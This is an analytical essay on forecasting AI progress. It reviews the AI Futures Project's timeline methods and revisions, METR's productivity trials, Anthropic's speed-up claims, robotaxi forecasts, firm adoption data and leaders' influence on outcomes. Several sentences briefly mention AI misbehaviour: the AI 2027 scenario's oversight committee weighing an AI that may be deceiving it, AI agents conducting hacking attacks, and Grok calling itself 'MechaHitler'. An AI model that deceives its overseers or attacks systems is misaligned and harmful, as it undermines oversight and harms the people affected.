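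The doubling time also came largely from Anthropic. Its employees' estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra output (uplift minus one) grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos model was better than the company's own trend predicted. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to 5, partly because he respected the judgement of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. If staff always exaggerate the extra output by the same proportion, the doubling time is still right, but the current uplift is too high and the date too early. If Anthropic uses AI better than its competitors do, the estimate is a poor guide to them.

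The revenue method extrapolates the leading AI developer's revenue until it reaches a level the authors guess would go with Automated Coder. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly tenfold a year. The authors expected growth to slow, so they used five- to sevenfold instead. At those rates, reaching any given revenue takes 18% to 43% longer than at tenfold growth. The method doesn't model how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers, or what profit margin it sets. Managers decide both, so revenue could rise or fall without any change in what the AI can do.

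Each author combines the three methods, giving the most weight to uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the values for all three himself. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing the values but may still have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

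### One company at full speed

OpenBrain represents whichever company is ahead, as does the unnamed project in the AI Futures Model. The project's computing power and staff grow along assumed paths. A reader who wanted to predict when Google or Meta would reach the Automated Coder milestone would have to estimate how far that company is from the lead.

The model also leaves out decisions to slow down, although the scenario's ending depends on one. *AI 2027* has two endings, which split when a small oversight committee decides whether OpenBrain should continue with an AI that may be deceiving it. The scenario could present both endings without saying how likely each was, but a forecast with a date has to account for that probability or leave it out.

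Until August 2026, the project did not make clear whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical delays such as government intervention. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but the authors had given this little thought, and some had assumed that there would be no such delays. They then decided that every forecast would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, which they considered more informative than trying to estimate the likelihood of various degrees of slowdown.

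The condition lets them concentrate on engineering, where they know most, and keeps a change in politics from looking like a change in the technology. But their dates are no longer forecasts of when the milestone will actually arrive. For a real date, a reader has to add the missing part:

P(arrival by a date) = P(full speed) × P(arrival if full speed) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival if slowdown)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 at full speed and a 20% chance after a slowdown, and that the chance of a slowdown is 40%. The overall probability is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 44%. If the milestone doesn't arrive by then, the authors can't tell from the date alone whether they misjudged the technology or somebody chose to slow it down.

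AI development may slow down. After AI agents carried out several hacking attacks in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported the idea, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. In November the forecasters themselves called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their dates assume no slowdown, so that assumption will be false if they succeed.

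### Grading the trends

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. A pace of 100% would mean that each measure had advanced as quickly as they had predicted. The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
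| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The benchmark score had started at 72%, so it made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Time horizons are harder to grade because a graph the authors shared in 2025 contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasting model in which superhuman coders arrived in March 2027, but only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph. The model's forecast was therefore good, but anyone who relied on the graph would have expected much faster growth.

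The overall figure also depends on how the authors combined the measures. They first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. The authors preferred the lower figure because they are most unsure how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce.

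Of the measures of AI's usefulness, uplift (how much AI tools speed up research) fell furthest behind the scenario. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure obscured this, because it was an average that mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, while uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The project replied that the leading laboratories' revenue, a sign of practical value, had since passed the scenario's figure. Much of the shortfall in uplift arose because the project lowered its estimate of how much AI tools sped up research in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario.

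By August the authors estimated the pace at 70% to 90%. This may overstate the improvement since February, because they had also dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025, when SWE-Bench scores were well behind the forecast.

In the scenario, the rapid progress that follows automated coding begins around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027, and at 75%, after 28 months, in August 2027. The authors expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, so in February they moved the 65% date from late 2027 to mid-2028.

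### Grading the claims about companies and governments

AI 2027 put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American competitors. In February, the AI Futures Project estimated the actual lead at zero to two months. This error has little effect on the date of the first Automated Coder, but it changes how much one company's decisions matter. A company with a six-month lead can pause for a few months and stay ahead, but if its lead is one month, a competitor will probably overtake it, so pausing alone would hardly delay the frontier.

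In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power in mid-2026. The authors had found no sign of this by August. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of protection against criminal hackers and disloyal employees that OpenBrain had by then in the scenario.

Some claims about China held up. The scenario had the leading Chinese company about six months behind OpenBrain, and the authors' August comparison put the gap at about four months, though they thought the true gap might be larger. They still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power. These two claims depend on trends in models and chips, while the failed prediction of a merger depended on a decision by the Chinese leadership.

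Individual companies also caused surprises. AI 2027 predicted that AI systems in ordinary use would no longer behave as badly as they had in the most notorious incidents of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025, xAI's Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". It is unclear whether this counts against the prediction, which covered only behaviour that users had not encouraged, because Grok was partly responding to users.

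Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), has a similar record. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the scenario's technical forecasts held up, including chatbots that reason in notes to themselves and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but that most of its political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts did not. The record covers only two scenarios by the same lead author, and political claims are harder to grade than benchmark scores. Still, in both he was better at predicting what the field as a whole would achieve than what governments would decide.

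### How the medians moved

The authors' median forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The table covers different milestones, so its dates are comparable only within a row. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would choose over even the best team of human researchers in the world.

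| Revision | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AGI | – | 2031 to 2033 | Corrected model and new data |
| November 2025 | AGI | – | 2033 to 2035 | New model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Early 2032 to mid-2030 | New data and judgement |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 to 2027 | About 2030 to 2027 | New data from Anthropic |

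The model and its corrections played a large part in the 2025 forecast revisions. Lifland attributed the first revision to corrections made after the model's publication and to a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, but he did not say how much each contributed. He attributed the second revision to early results from the new AI Futures Model.

When the AI Futures Project published that model at the end of December, newspapers reported a long delay, which The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* put at about three years. The project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such reports compared the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to around 2030.

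AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April 2026 revision. The group shortened the doubling time after adding new models and METR's revised measurements. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from three years to one, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In the simple calculation above, these changes together bring the date forward by about two years. The shorter doubling time accounts for two thirds to three quarters of this, depending on which change is applied first, and the lower threshold accounts for the rest.

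AI 2027 gave a little weight to predictions by researchers at AI companies, some of whom expected automated research even sooner than the forecast did. Although this was information about particular companies, the project used it to estimate when the first company would automate research, not which company that would be.

The August revision changed the method a great deal, but its new uplift and revenue estimates gave median dates close to the old ones.

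### Lifland's allowance for unknown errors

Lifland usually adds time to the model's result to allow for undiscovered mistakes, as he did for Automated Coder in January 2026. In April 2025 the model's forecast for superhuman coders was December 2028, and his own was 2030. By August 2026 he thought this adjustment had been right, but he planned a smaller one because the new model had been tested more.

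In January, however, he put AGI about a year and a half earlier than the model did, because the model left out AI's effect on the design and production of computer hardware and on the economy in general. Halstead, who published his own forecasts for the first time in August, also thought the model was too confident. He lowered its chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

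Adding time to a model's forecast makes it more accurate only if such models tend to give dates that are too early. The correction to the 2025 model supported that view, but the evidence from late 2026 counts against it. If Lifland's latest forecast is right, the time he added made his earlier forecasts less accurate.

### The shortening in November 2026

METR's investigation of Anthropic was the main cause of the largest revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This AI must be able to do all the coding as well as choose and interpret experiments, so they should also expect an Automated Coder by then.

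They began with METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about 1.9 times its earlier rate and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Counting only AI's contribution, the rate would be about 1.7 times the earlier one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7 by November. When they reproduced the *AI 2027* scenario in their model, progress reached that speed only around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press report. On this measure, events were five months ahead of the scenario.

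This is a reversal, because AI's contribution to research had been one of the slowest measures in August. Anthropic may have accelerated very quickly, the earlier estimates may have been too low, or METR's may be too high. The forecasters looked for the reason their model had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

They then tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
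|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's employees report | Mid-2028 |

The first method discards nearly all the simulated futures, because so few had reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. Those that remain tend to grow fastest, so the result depends heavily on the 1.7 being right. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later.

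Outsiders can't check that number properly because METR's 80% rests largely on the evidence that Anthropic withheld, though the benchmark scores behind the 1.9 are public. If AI caused only half of the increase, the speed-up would be 1.45. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report leaves out too much, and Cotra, who now works at METR, also wants far more concrete evidence. Naam also cites task lengths inside OpenAI that are far below those in *AI 2027*.

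Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting and that much of the shift should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster pace. If he is right, part of the November revision corrects for the forecasters' earlier reluctance to believe the companies.

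## Forecasts of deployment and adoption compared with what happened

The AI Futures Project's latest dates depend on how much AI speeds up the people who use it. In early 2025, METR measured this effect in a randomised trial of experienced programmers, after asking the programmers and outside experts to predict the result.

### The 2025 trial of AI coding tools

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code. Domenic Denicola, for example, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

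Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took an average of two hours each.

| | Effect of AI on time per task | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
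|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The 95% range for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from any of the average forecasts. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown.

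The experts knew which projects were in the trial and how much experience the developers had with AI tools, and they stood to earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. But their forecasts were close to what earlier trials would suggest. In two of those trials, programmers worked 21% and 56% faster with AI, but on artificial tasks, one of which was to write a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues think AI helped less in their trial partly because the developers knew their code well and the projects were large and complex. The experts had this information but seem to have given it too little weight.

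The developers came closer than the experts but also got the direction wrong, and after weeks of using AI they still believed it had helped them. METR paid them by the hour, so they had no obvious financial reason to be too optimistic about AI.

### Differences between developers and between tasks

The trial provides little evidence that developers differed in how well they used AI. AI slowed down 12 of the 16, but each developer completed only about 15 tasks, and the width of the trial's overall range implies that an estimate for one person is about four times less precise than the overall estimate. If AI had slowed every developer by exactly 19%, chance alone would have made it look helpful for four or five of them. The only developer with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor worked faster with AI, but one person is too few to show that practice helps.

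AI did not slow developers down on the third of tasks where they had expected it to save the most time. On the other tasks, the less time they had expected it to save, the more it slowed them down. They knew which tasks suited AI but overestimated its benefit throughout. A forecaster could have used their ranking of the tasks without accepting their estimate of the average time saved.

Later evidence suggests that individuals can differ a great deal in how much time AI saves them. METR (2026) estimated the time that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saved seven of its technical staff in January 2026, using records of their work with the agent. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, and may have been higher for people who ran several agents at once. The true gains are probably much smaller, because the figures cover only tasks for which people chose to use the agent. Even so, an average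 for METR would describe few of these seven people well.

### The developers missing from the follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (range 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (range 15% less to 9% more).

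METR considers these results unreliable because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

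In a hypothetical example, AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and doesn't change the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, it saves 25% of the total time. But if the developer keeps two thirds of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, only a quarter of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving falls to 12.5%. The people and tasks with the largest gains are the most likely to be missing, so the trial probably underestimates the average gain. It is even less informative about the most enthusiastic users, who matter most for forecasting what happens inside an AI company.

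*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the data with assumptions chosen to favour large gains, to see how large a speed-up selection could be hiding. It finds a speed-up of about 20%. The missing developers could therefore plausibly account for a modest gain, but this analysis does not support a twofold or fourfold one with the tools of late 2025.

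In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had AI, so nobody had a reason to refuse. METR randomly gave them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This pilot study used only one task and didn't test how either model compares with having no AI.

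### How much AI speeds up Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's employees have reported much larger gains than either trial found. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the median researcher said in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. The average estimate for Mythos was four times. By October, according to The Indian Express, users of the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive.

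A literal fourfold gain would require AI to be as useful as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, meetings included. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, makes this point in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and thinks such a gain very unlikely. Todd points out that the survey was informal and that the heaviest users were the most likely to answer, and he cites an estimate of about 1.6 times from Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt.

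METR has repeatedly warned against relying on such surveys. In its review of an Anthropic risk report from February, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other problems. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also regarded the October figure as very weak evidence, because employees had answered quick polls on Slack with little thought.

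People may also mean different things by productivity. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, which can differ from how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to build in minutes an interactive data display that might have taken days by hand. If the researcher would never have bothered to build it by hand, AI has sped up the task enormously while adding little value.

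Other evidence from Anthropic is less subjective but still hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that each line of code is as useful and concise as before. That is a strong assumption, since AI makes it easy to write long programs of little value. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation.

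Even a true 12-fold gain for individuals would not make the company's models improve 12 times as fast. Suppose people's work takes up half the time of a research project, and waiting for experiments to run takes up the other half. If AI makes the people 12 times faster and leaves the waiting unchanged, the project takes 0.5/12 + 0.5 = 0.54 of the original time, so it runs about 1.85 times as fast. This happens to be close to METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's benchmark scores.

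In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. An internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, however, The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

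These statements may be compatible. AI could be contributing a lot while other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining why new Gemini models were coming out faster, and a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. Or the situation may have changed in the weeks between the two statements.

| Whose figure | What it compares | Speed-up |
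|---|---|---|
| Returning developers in METR's follow-up | Measured time per task with and without AI | 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | Their own estimate of their productivity with and without AI | 12 |
| Anthropic's code | Amount merged per day in spring 2026 and in 2021–2024 | 8 |
| Anthropic's models | Growth in benchmark scores after and before October 2025 | 1.9 |
| All developers' models | Growth in benchmark scores after and before October 2025 | 1.4 |
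| Google DeepMind's models | Growth in an internal capability index over time | Not significant |

Only the last three rows concern the pace of AI progress, and Google's index may not be comparable with the one METR used. If the figures are roughly right, a forecaster who applied the industry figure of 1.4 to both companies would have underestimated Anthropic and overestimated Google DeepMind. AI wrote much of the code at both companies, so a forecaster could not have distinguished them by whether they used it.

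Companies also choose which figures to publish. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic put the figure just below two and added that the true one might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement accurately described the private estimate, but it would have led many readers to imagine a smaller number. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said the exact speed-up was hard to determine, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

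### The prediction that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. In October 2025, the month after the six-month deadline, Amodei told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with.

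Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* concludes that AI's share of code at Anthropic had not reached 90%, while acknowledging that the situation was complicated. AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed (added to the company's permanent store) and a larger share of single-use scripts. Whether the total reached 90% therefore depended partly on which code was counted, and Redwood Research counted committed code.

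The prediction was clearly too early for the software industry as a whole. In February 2026, five months after the deadline, METR put Claude Code's share of commits on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, at about 4%. That figure leaves out other AI tools and any AI-written code that people submitted under their own names, but it is hard to see how those could bring the total near 90%. Amodei's forecast was roughly right about the direction at his own company, but badly wrong if he meant everyone else. His company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, so his view from inside it was a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

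A forecaster would also have been wrong to infer a tenfold gain in productivity from the 90% figure. Redwood guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, partly because AI lets people produce so much code of little value. One reader objected that good companies check the code they commit, so a gain that small would require a large fall in its quality. But the gain can be small even if quality holds up. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's time and AI eliminates that work, the engineer is only about 1.7 times as fast (1/0.6). At the prediction's deadline, Anthropic's employees were reporting a speed-up of just 20% to 40%.

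Anthropic has made a larger forecast whose outcome is not yet known. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. In late 2025 Redwood gave this about a 6% chance. It worked out that Anthropic's research engineers would first need to be working 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times by June and five times by September. Polls of the company's staff put the speedup ahead of that schedule, but Greenblatt's spring estimate of 1.6 times was behind it. Whether progress is on schedule therefore depends on whether one trusts the staff's estimates.

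Redwood's expectations for 2026 now look too cautious. It expected that by early 2027 AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. METR's November update put the time horizon at about a working week. Even if the horizon for a company's own tasks is half as long, as Redwood assumes, it would be about 20 hours. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

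Anthropic's insiders were too early about code in 2025, but their belief that progress was about to accelerate held up better than the outsiders' doubts. They could see unreleased models, which helps in forecasting a few months ahead. They also had reasons to sound optimistic, since the company was raising money and selling coding tools. Neither factor fully explains their record, because the developers in METR's trial had neither and were also too optimistic. The insiders were better at predicting the direction of change than its size or date.

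### Tesla's and Waymo's robotaxis

Robotaxis provide a longer record of forecasts by insiders. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, in Austin, Texas, with a small fleet and an employee in every car. A month later Musk said the service would probably reach about half the US population by the end of the year, if regulators agreed. At the end of the year it covered only parts of Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the Bay Area cars still had a person behind the wheel.

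Alphabet's Waymo was also far too optimistic at first. In March 2018 it announced plans for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, to be built over two years, that could provide a million trips a day. In spring 2025 it had about 1,500 vehicles and provided about 250,000 paid trips a week, or about 36,000 a day, less than 4% of the million. But Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, nearly five years before Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers.

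The engineers at both companies knew far more about their vehicles than any outsider, yet both companies missed their announced plans by years. Musk had an additional reason to give early dates, because Tesla was already selling customers a package called Full Self-Driving. That incentive may explain why he repeated the mistake for so long, but it explains less about why Waymo also made it, since Waymo had no such product to sell to drivers.

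Once Waymo's service was running, its past growth predicted its later growth better than its early plans did. Its paid trips rose from about 150,000 a week in October 2024 to about 450,000 in December 2025, somewhat faster than the yearly doubling that the superforecaster Dan Mayland had assumed for its market share. His forecast was still based on one company's record. A general robotaxi trend that weighted Tesla and Waymo equally would have been much less useful for predicting either company.

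### Which firms adopt AI

In *AI Adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2024) analysed a US government survey of 850,000 firms from 2018, long before ChatGPT. Fewer than 6% of the firms used any of five technologies linked to AI, such as machine learning and voice recognition. But these firms tended to be large and employed just over 18% of workers. Most of the very largest firms used at least one of the technologies. Adoption also varied widely between industries.

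AI use also varied with the owner, at least among young firms. It was highest where owners were younger, better educated and more experienced, and had started the business to bring new ideas to market. It was also more common in firms with venture capital. These are correlations, and an ambitious owner may choose an industry where AI is useful or attract investors who encourage its use. A forecaster therefore can't use the study to estimate how much adoption would change if the same firm had a different owner.

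Recent surveys show how much the national adoption rate depends on the question. The share of firms that had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025, according to the US Census Bureau's regular business survey. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70% of firms used AI. They asked about any active use and covered a different range of firm sizes and countries, so forecasts of 10% and 70% could both have been right.

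The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. More than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, so someone who correctly predicted adoption could still have been wrong about productivity at most of these firms. Executives still expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, but their forecasts can't be scored until about 2029.

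### Applying a national rate to one firm

A national adoption rate can be right and still be a poor forecast for a particular firm. Suppose 6% of all firms use AI, as in the 2018 survey, but 55% of very large firms do. A forecaster who gives every firm a 6% chance of using AI will have an expected Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.06 across all firms, which looks excellent. For very large firms, the same forecast scores about 0.49, roughly twice the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

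Using the rate for firms of the same size lowers the score for large firms to 0.25. To do better, the forecaster has to know something about the individual firm. Suppose half of these firms have a chief executive who favours AI and half have one who distrusts it, and 90% of the first group and 20% of the second adopt it. The average is still 55%, but a forecaster who knows which kind of executive runs each firm would score about 0.13.

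The same knowledge helps far less in forecasts about small firms. If the average adoption rate is 6%, and 10% of firms with enthusiastic owners adopt AI against 2% of the others, knowing which kind of owner a firm has improves the score by less than 0.002, because neither kind of firm is likely to adopt. Information about the people who run firms should help more as adoption spreads and more firms approach an even chance of adopting.

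Adoption rates also don't measure how much each firm uses AI. A firm where a few employees use a chatbot to write emails and a firm where everyone runs several coding agents at once may both answer "yes" in a census. METR's estimates for its own staff varied almost ninefold among seven people who all used the same tool. A national adoption rate therefore gives a manager almost no information about how much a particular firm will gain.

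## Outcomes that depended on one person or one company

Thousands of managers decide how quickly American firms adopt AI, and their differences partly cancel out in national statistics. Other AI outcomes depend on a single governor, board or company. How much a forecaster benefits from studying that actor depends partly on how much individuals usually affect outcomes. Social scientists have measured this effect for national leaders, chief executives and sports coaches.

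### How much leaders matter on average

A country can do well under a leader because the leader is good or because the leader is lucky. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed a test to tell the two apart:

1. Calculate how much of the variation in an outcome, such as yearly economic growth, goes with who was in charge.
2. Shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, keeping the length of each leader's time in office, and calculate it again.
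3. Repeat the shuffle many times and count how often a shuffled order fits better than the real one.

Suppose one leader serves for two years and the next for one. If leaders affect growth, growth should be more similar in the first two years than in the last two. If they don't, the real order should fit the growth data no better than a shuffled one.

The shuffling is essential because leaders often appear to matter when they don't. The real order of mayors in large American cities accounted for 60.8% of the variation in employment, but shuffled orders accounted for 60.6% on average. Local economies rise and fall over several years at a time, so whoever is mayor seems to deserve the credit or the blame.

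| Leaders | Outcome | Variation explained by the real order | Average for shuffled orders | Share of shuffled orders that fit better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National leaders, all countries | Economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| National leaders, lasting autocracies | Economic growth | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5% |
| National leaders, lasting democracies | Economic growth | 38.9% | 39.1% | 51% |
| US governors | State income | 16.6% | 15.4% | 24% |
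| US governors | Property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 4% |
| Chief executives | Return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 41% |
| Chief executives | Cash holdings | 16.9% | 14.8% | 3% |
| American football coaches | Wins | 35.0% | 31.8% | 1.5% |

National leaders clearly affect growth, except in countries that were democracies throughout. Governors affect crime and public finances, but the test did not detect an effect on income or employment. For chief executives, Berry and Fowler tested nine measures at nearly 600 large American firms, and only cash holdings passed the usual 5% threshold. If the nine tests were independent and chief executives made no difference, there would be a 37% chance of at least one such result.

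Even a clear effect may not help a forecaster much. Replacing an average national leader with one who is one standard deviation better adds about 1.5 percentage points to yearly economic growth. But a country's yearly growth has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so knowing exactly how good every leader was would reduce a forecaster's typical error only from 6 points to about 5.8.

An earlier study, Jones and Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), reached similar conclusions by examining how economic growth changed after leaders died in office. The timing of a heart attack or plane crash has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. Of the 77 leaders who had died in office without being assassinated, 57 had led countries with enough economic data (Kellogg Insight, *Do Leaders Matter?*). Growth changed far more than usual after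 these deaths, and the effect was strongest in autocracies.

A leader's sudden death may also disrupt a government no matter who takes over, which would make leaders seem to matter more than they do. Berry and Fowler cite later work in which growth averaged 0.2 points a year lower in the five years after such a death. Their own test is less vulnerable to this problem because it also covers ordinary changes of leader, and they find an effect of nearly the same size. The difference between autocracies and democracies is less certain, because Easterly and Pennings found leaders at least as important in democracies.

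### What a missing average effect implies

The result for chief executives doesn't mean that a company would do as well under anyone, because the test compares only people who got the job. Boards that hire carefully may end up with executives who perform about equally well, even if a person picked at random would ruin the firm. The test would also miss small effects, although Berry and Fowler had more data on chief executives than on national leaders.

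The main limitation of the test for AI forecasts is that it measures yearly results. A firm's return on assets depends on thousands of decisions, its competitors and the state of the economy. A chief executive's choice to hold back a new model for three months might not noticeably change that figure, but it would settle a question about the release date. Similarly, a governor with no measurable effect on state income can decide alone whether a bill becomes law.

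It also takes a long time to learn about an individual from past results. Berry and Fowler could not distinguish even the best four-year start by an American football coach from luck, and they needed at least five seasons to do so convincingly for any coach. Few AI executives have made that many comparable decisions, so forecasters usually have to rely on the executives' incentives and public statements.

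### Newsom's veto of California's AI safety bill

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. California's legislature passed it by a large majority in late August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature. The legislature could override a veto, but according to LAist's *Gavin Newsom vetoed 1 of every 5 bills in front of him* (2024), it had not done so since 1979.

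An aggregate forecast would have rated a veto unlikely. *Some Stats on 2024 Gubernatorial Bill Actions* (Micheli, 2024) reports that Governor Newsom vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills he received that year, or 15.7%, compared with an average of 15% over the previous decade. Newsom's own record would not have changed the forecast much, since he had vetoed less than 8% of bills in 2021 and about 15% in 2023.

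Prediction markets gave a much higher probability of a veto. A participant in the forum discussion *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?* started from the 15% base rate and asked what the traders knew. Two forecasters replied with estimates of 80% and 60%. They argued that Newsom wanted a future in national politics, so he had more reason than state legislators to avoid angering large technology companies and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Pelosi had publicly opposed the bill, which was very unusual for a state bill by a fellow Democrat. However, market prices don't always reflect what traders believe. The forecaster who estimated 60% said his bet was largely an emotional hedge, so he would at least win something if he disliked the outcome.

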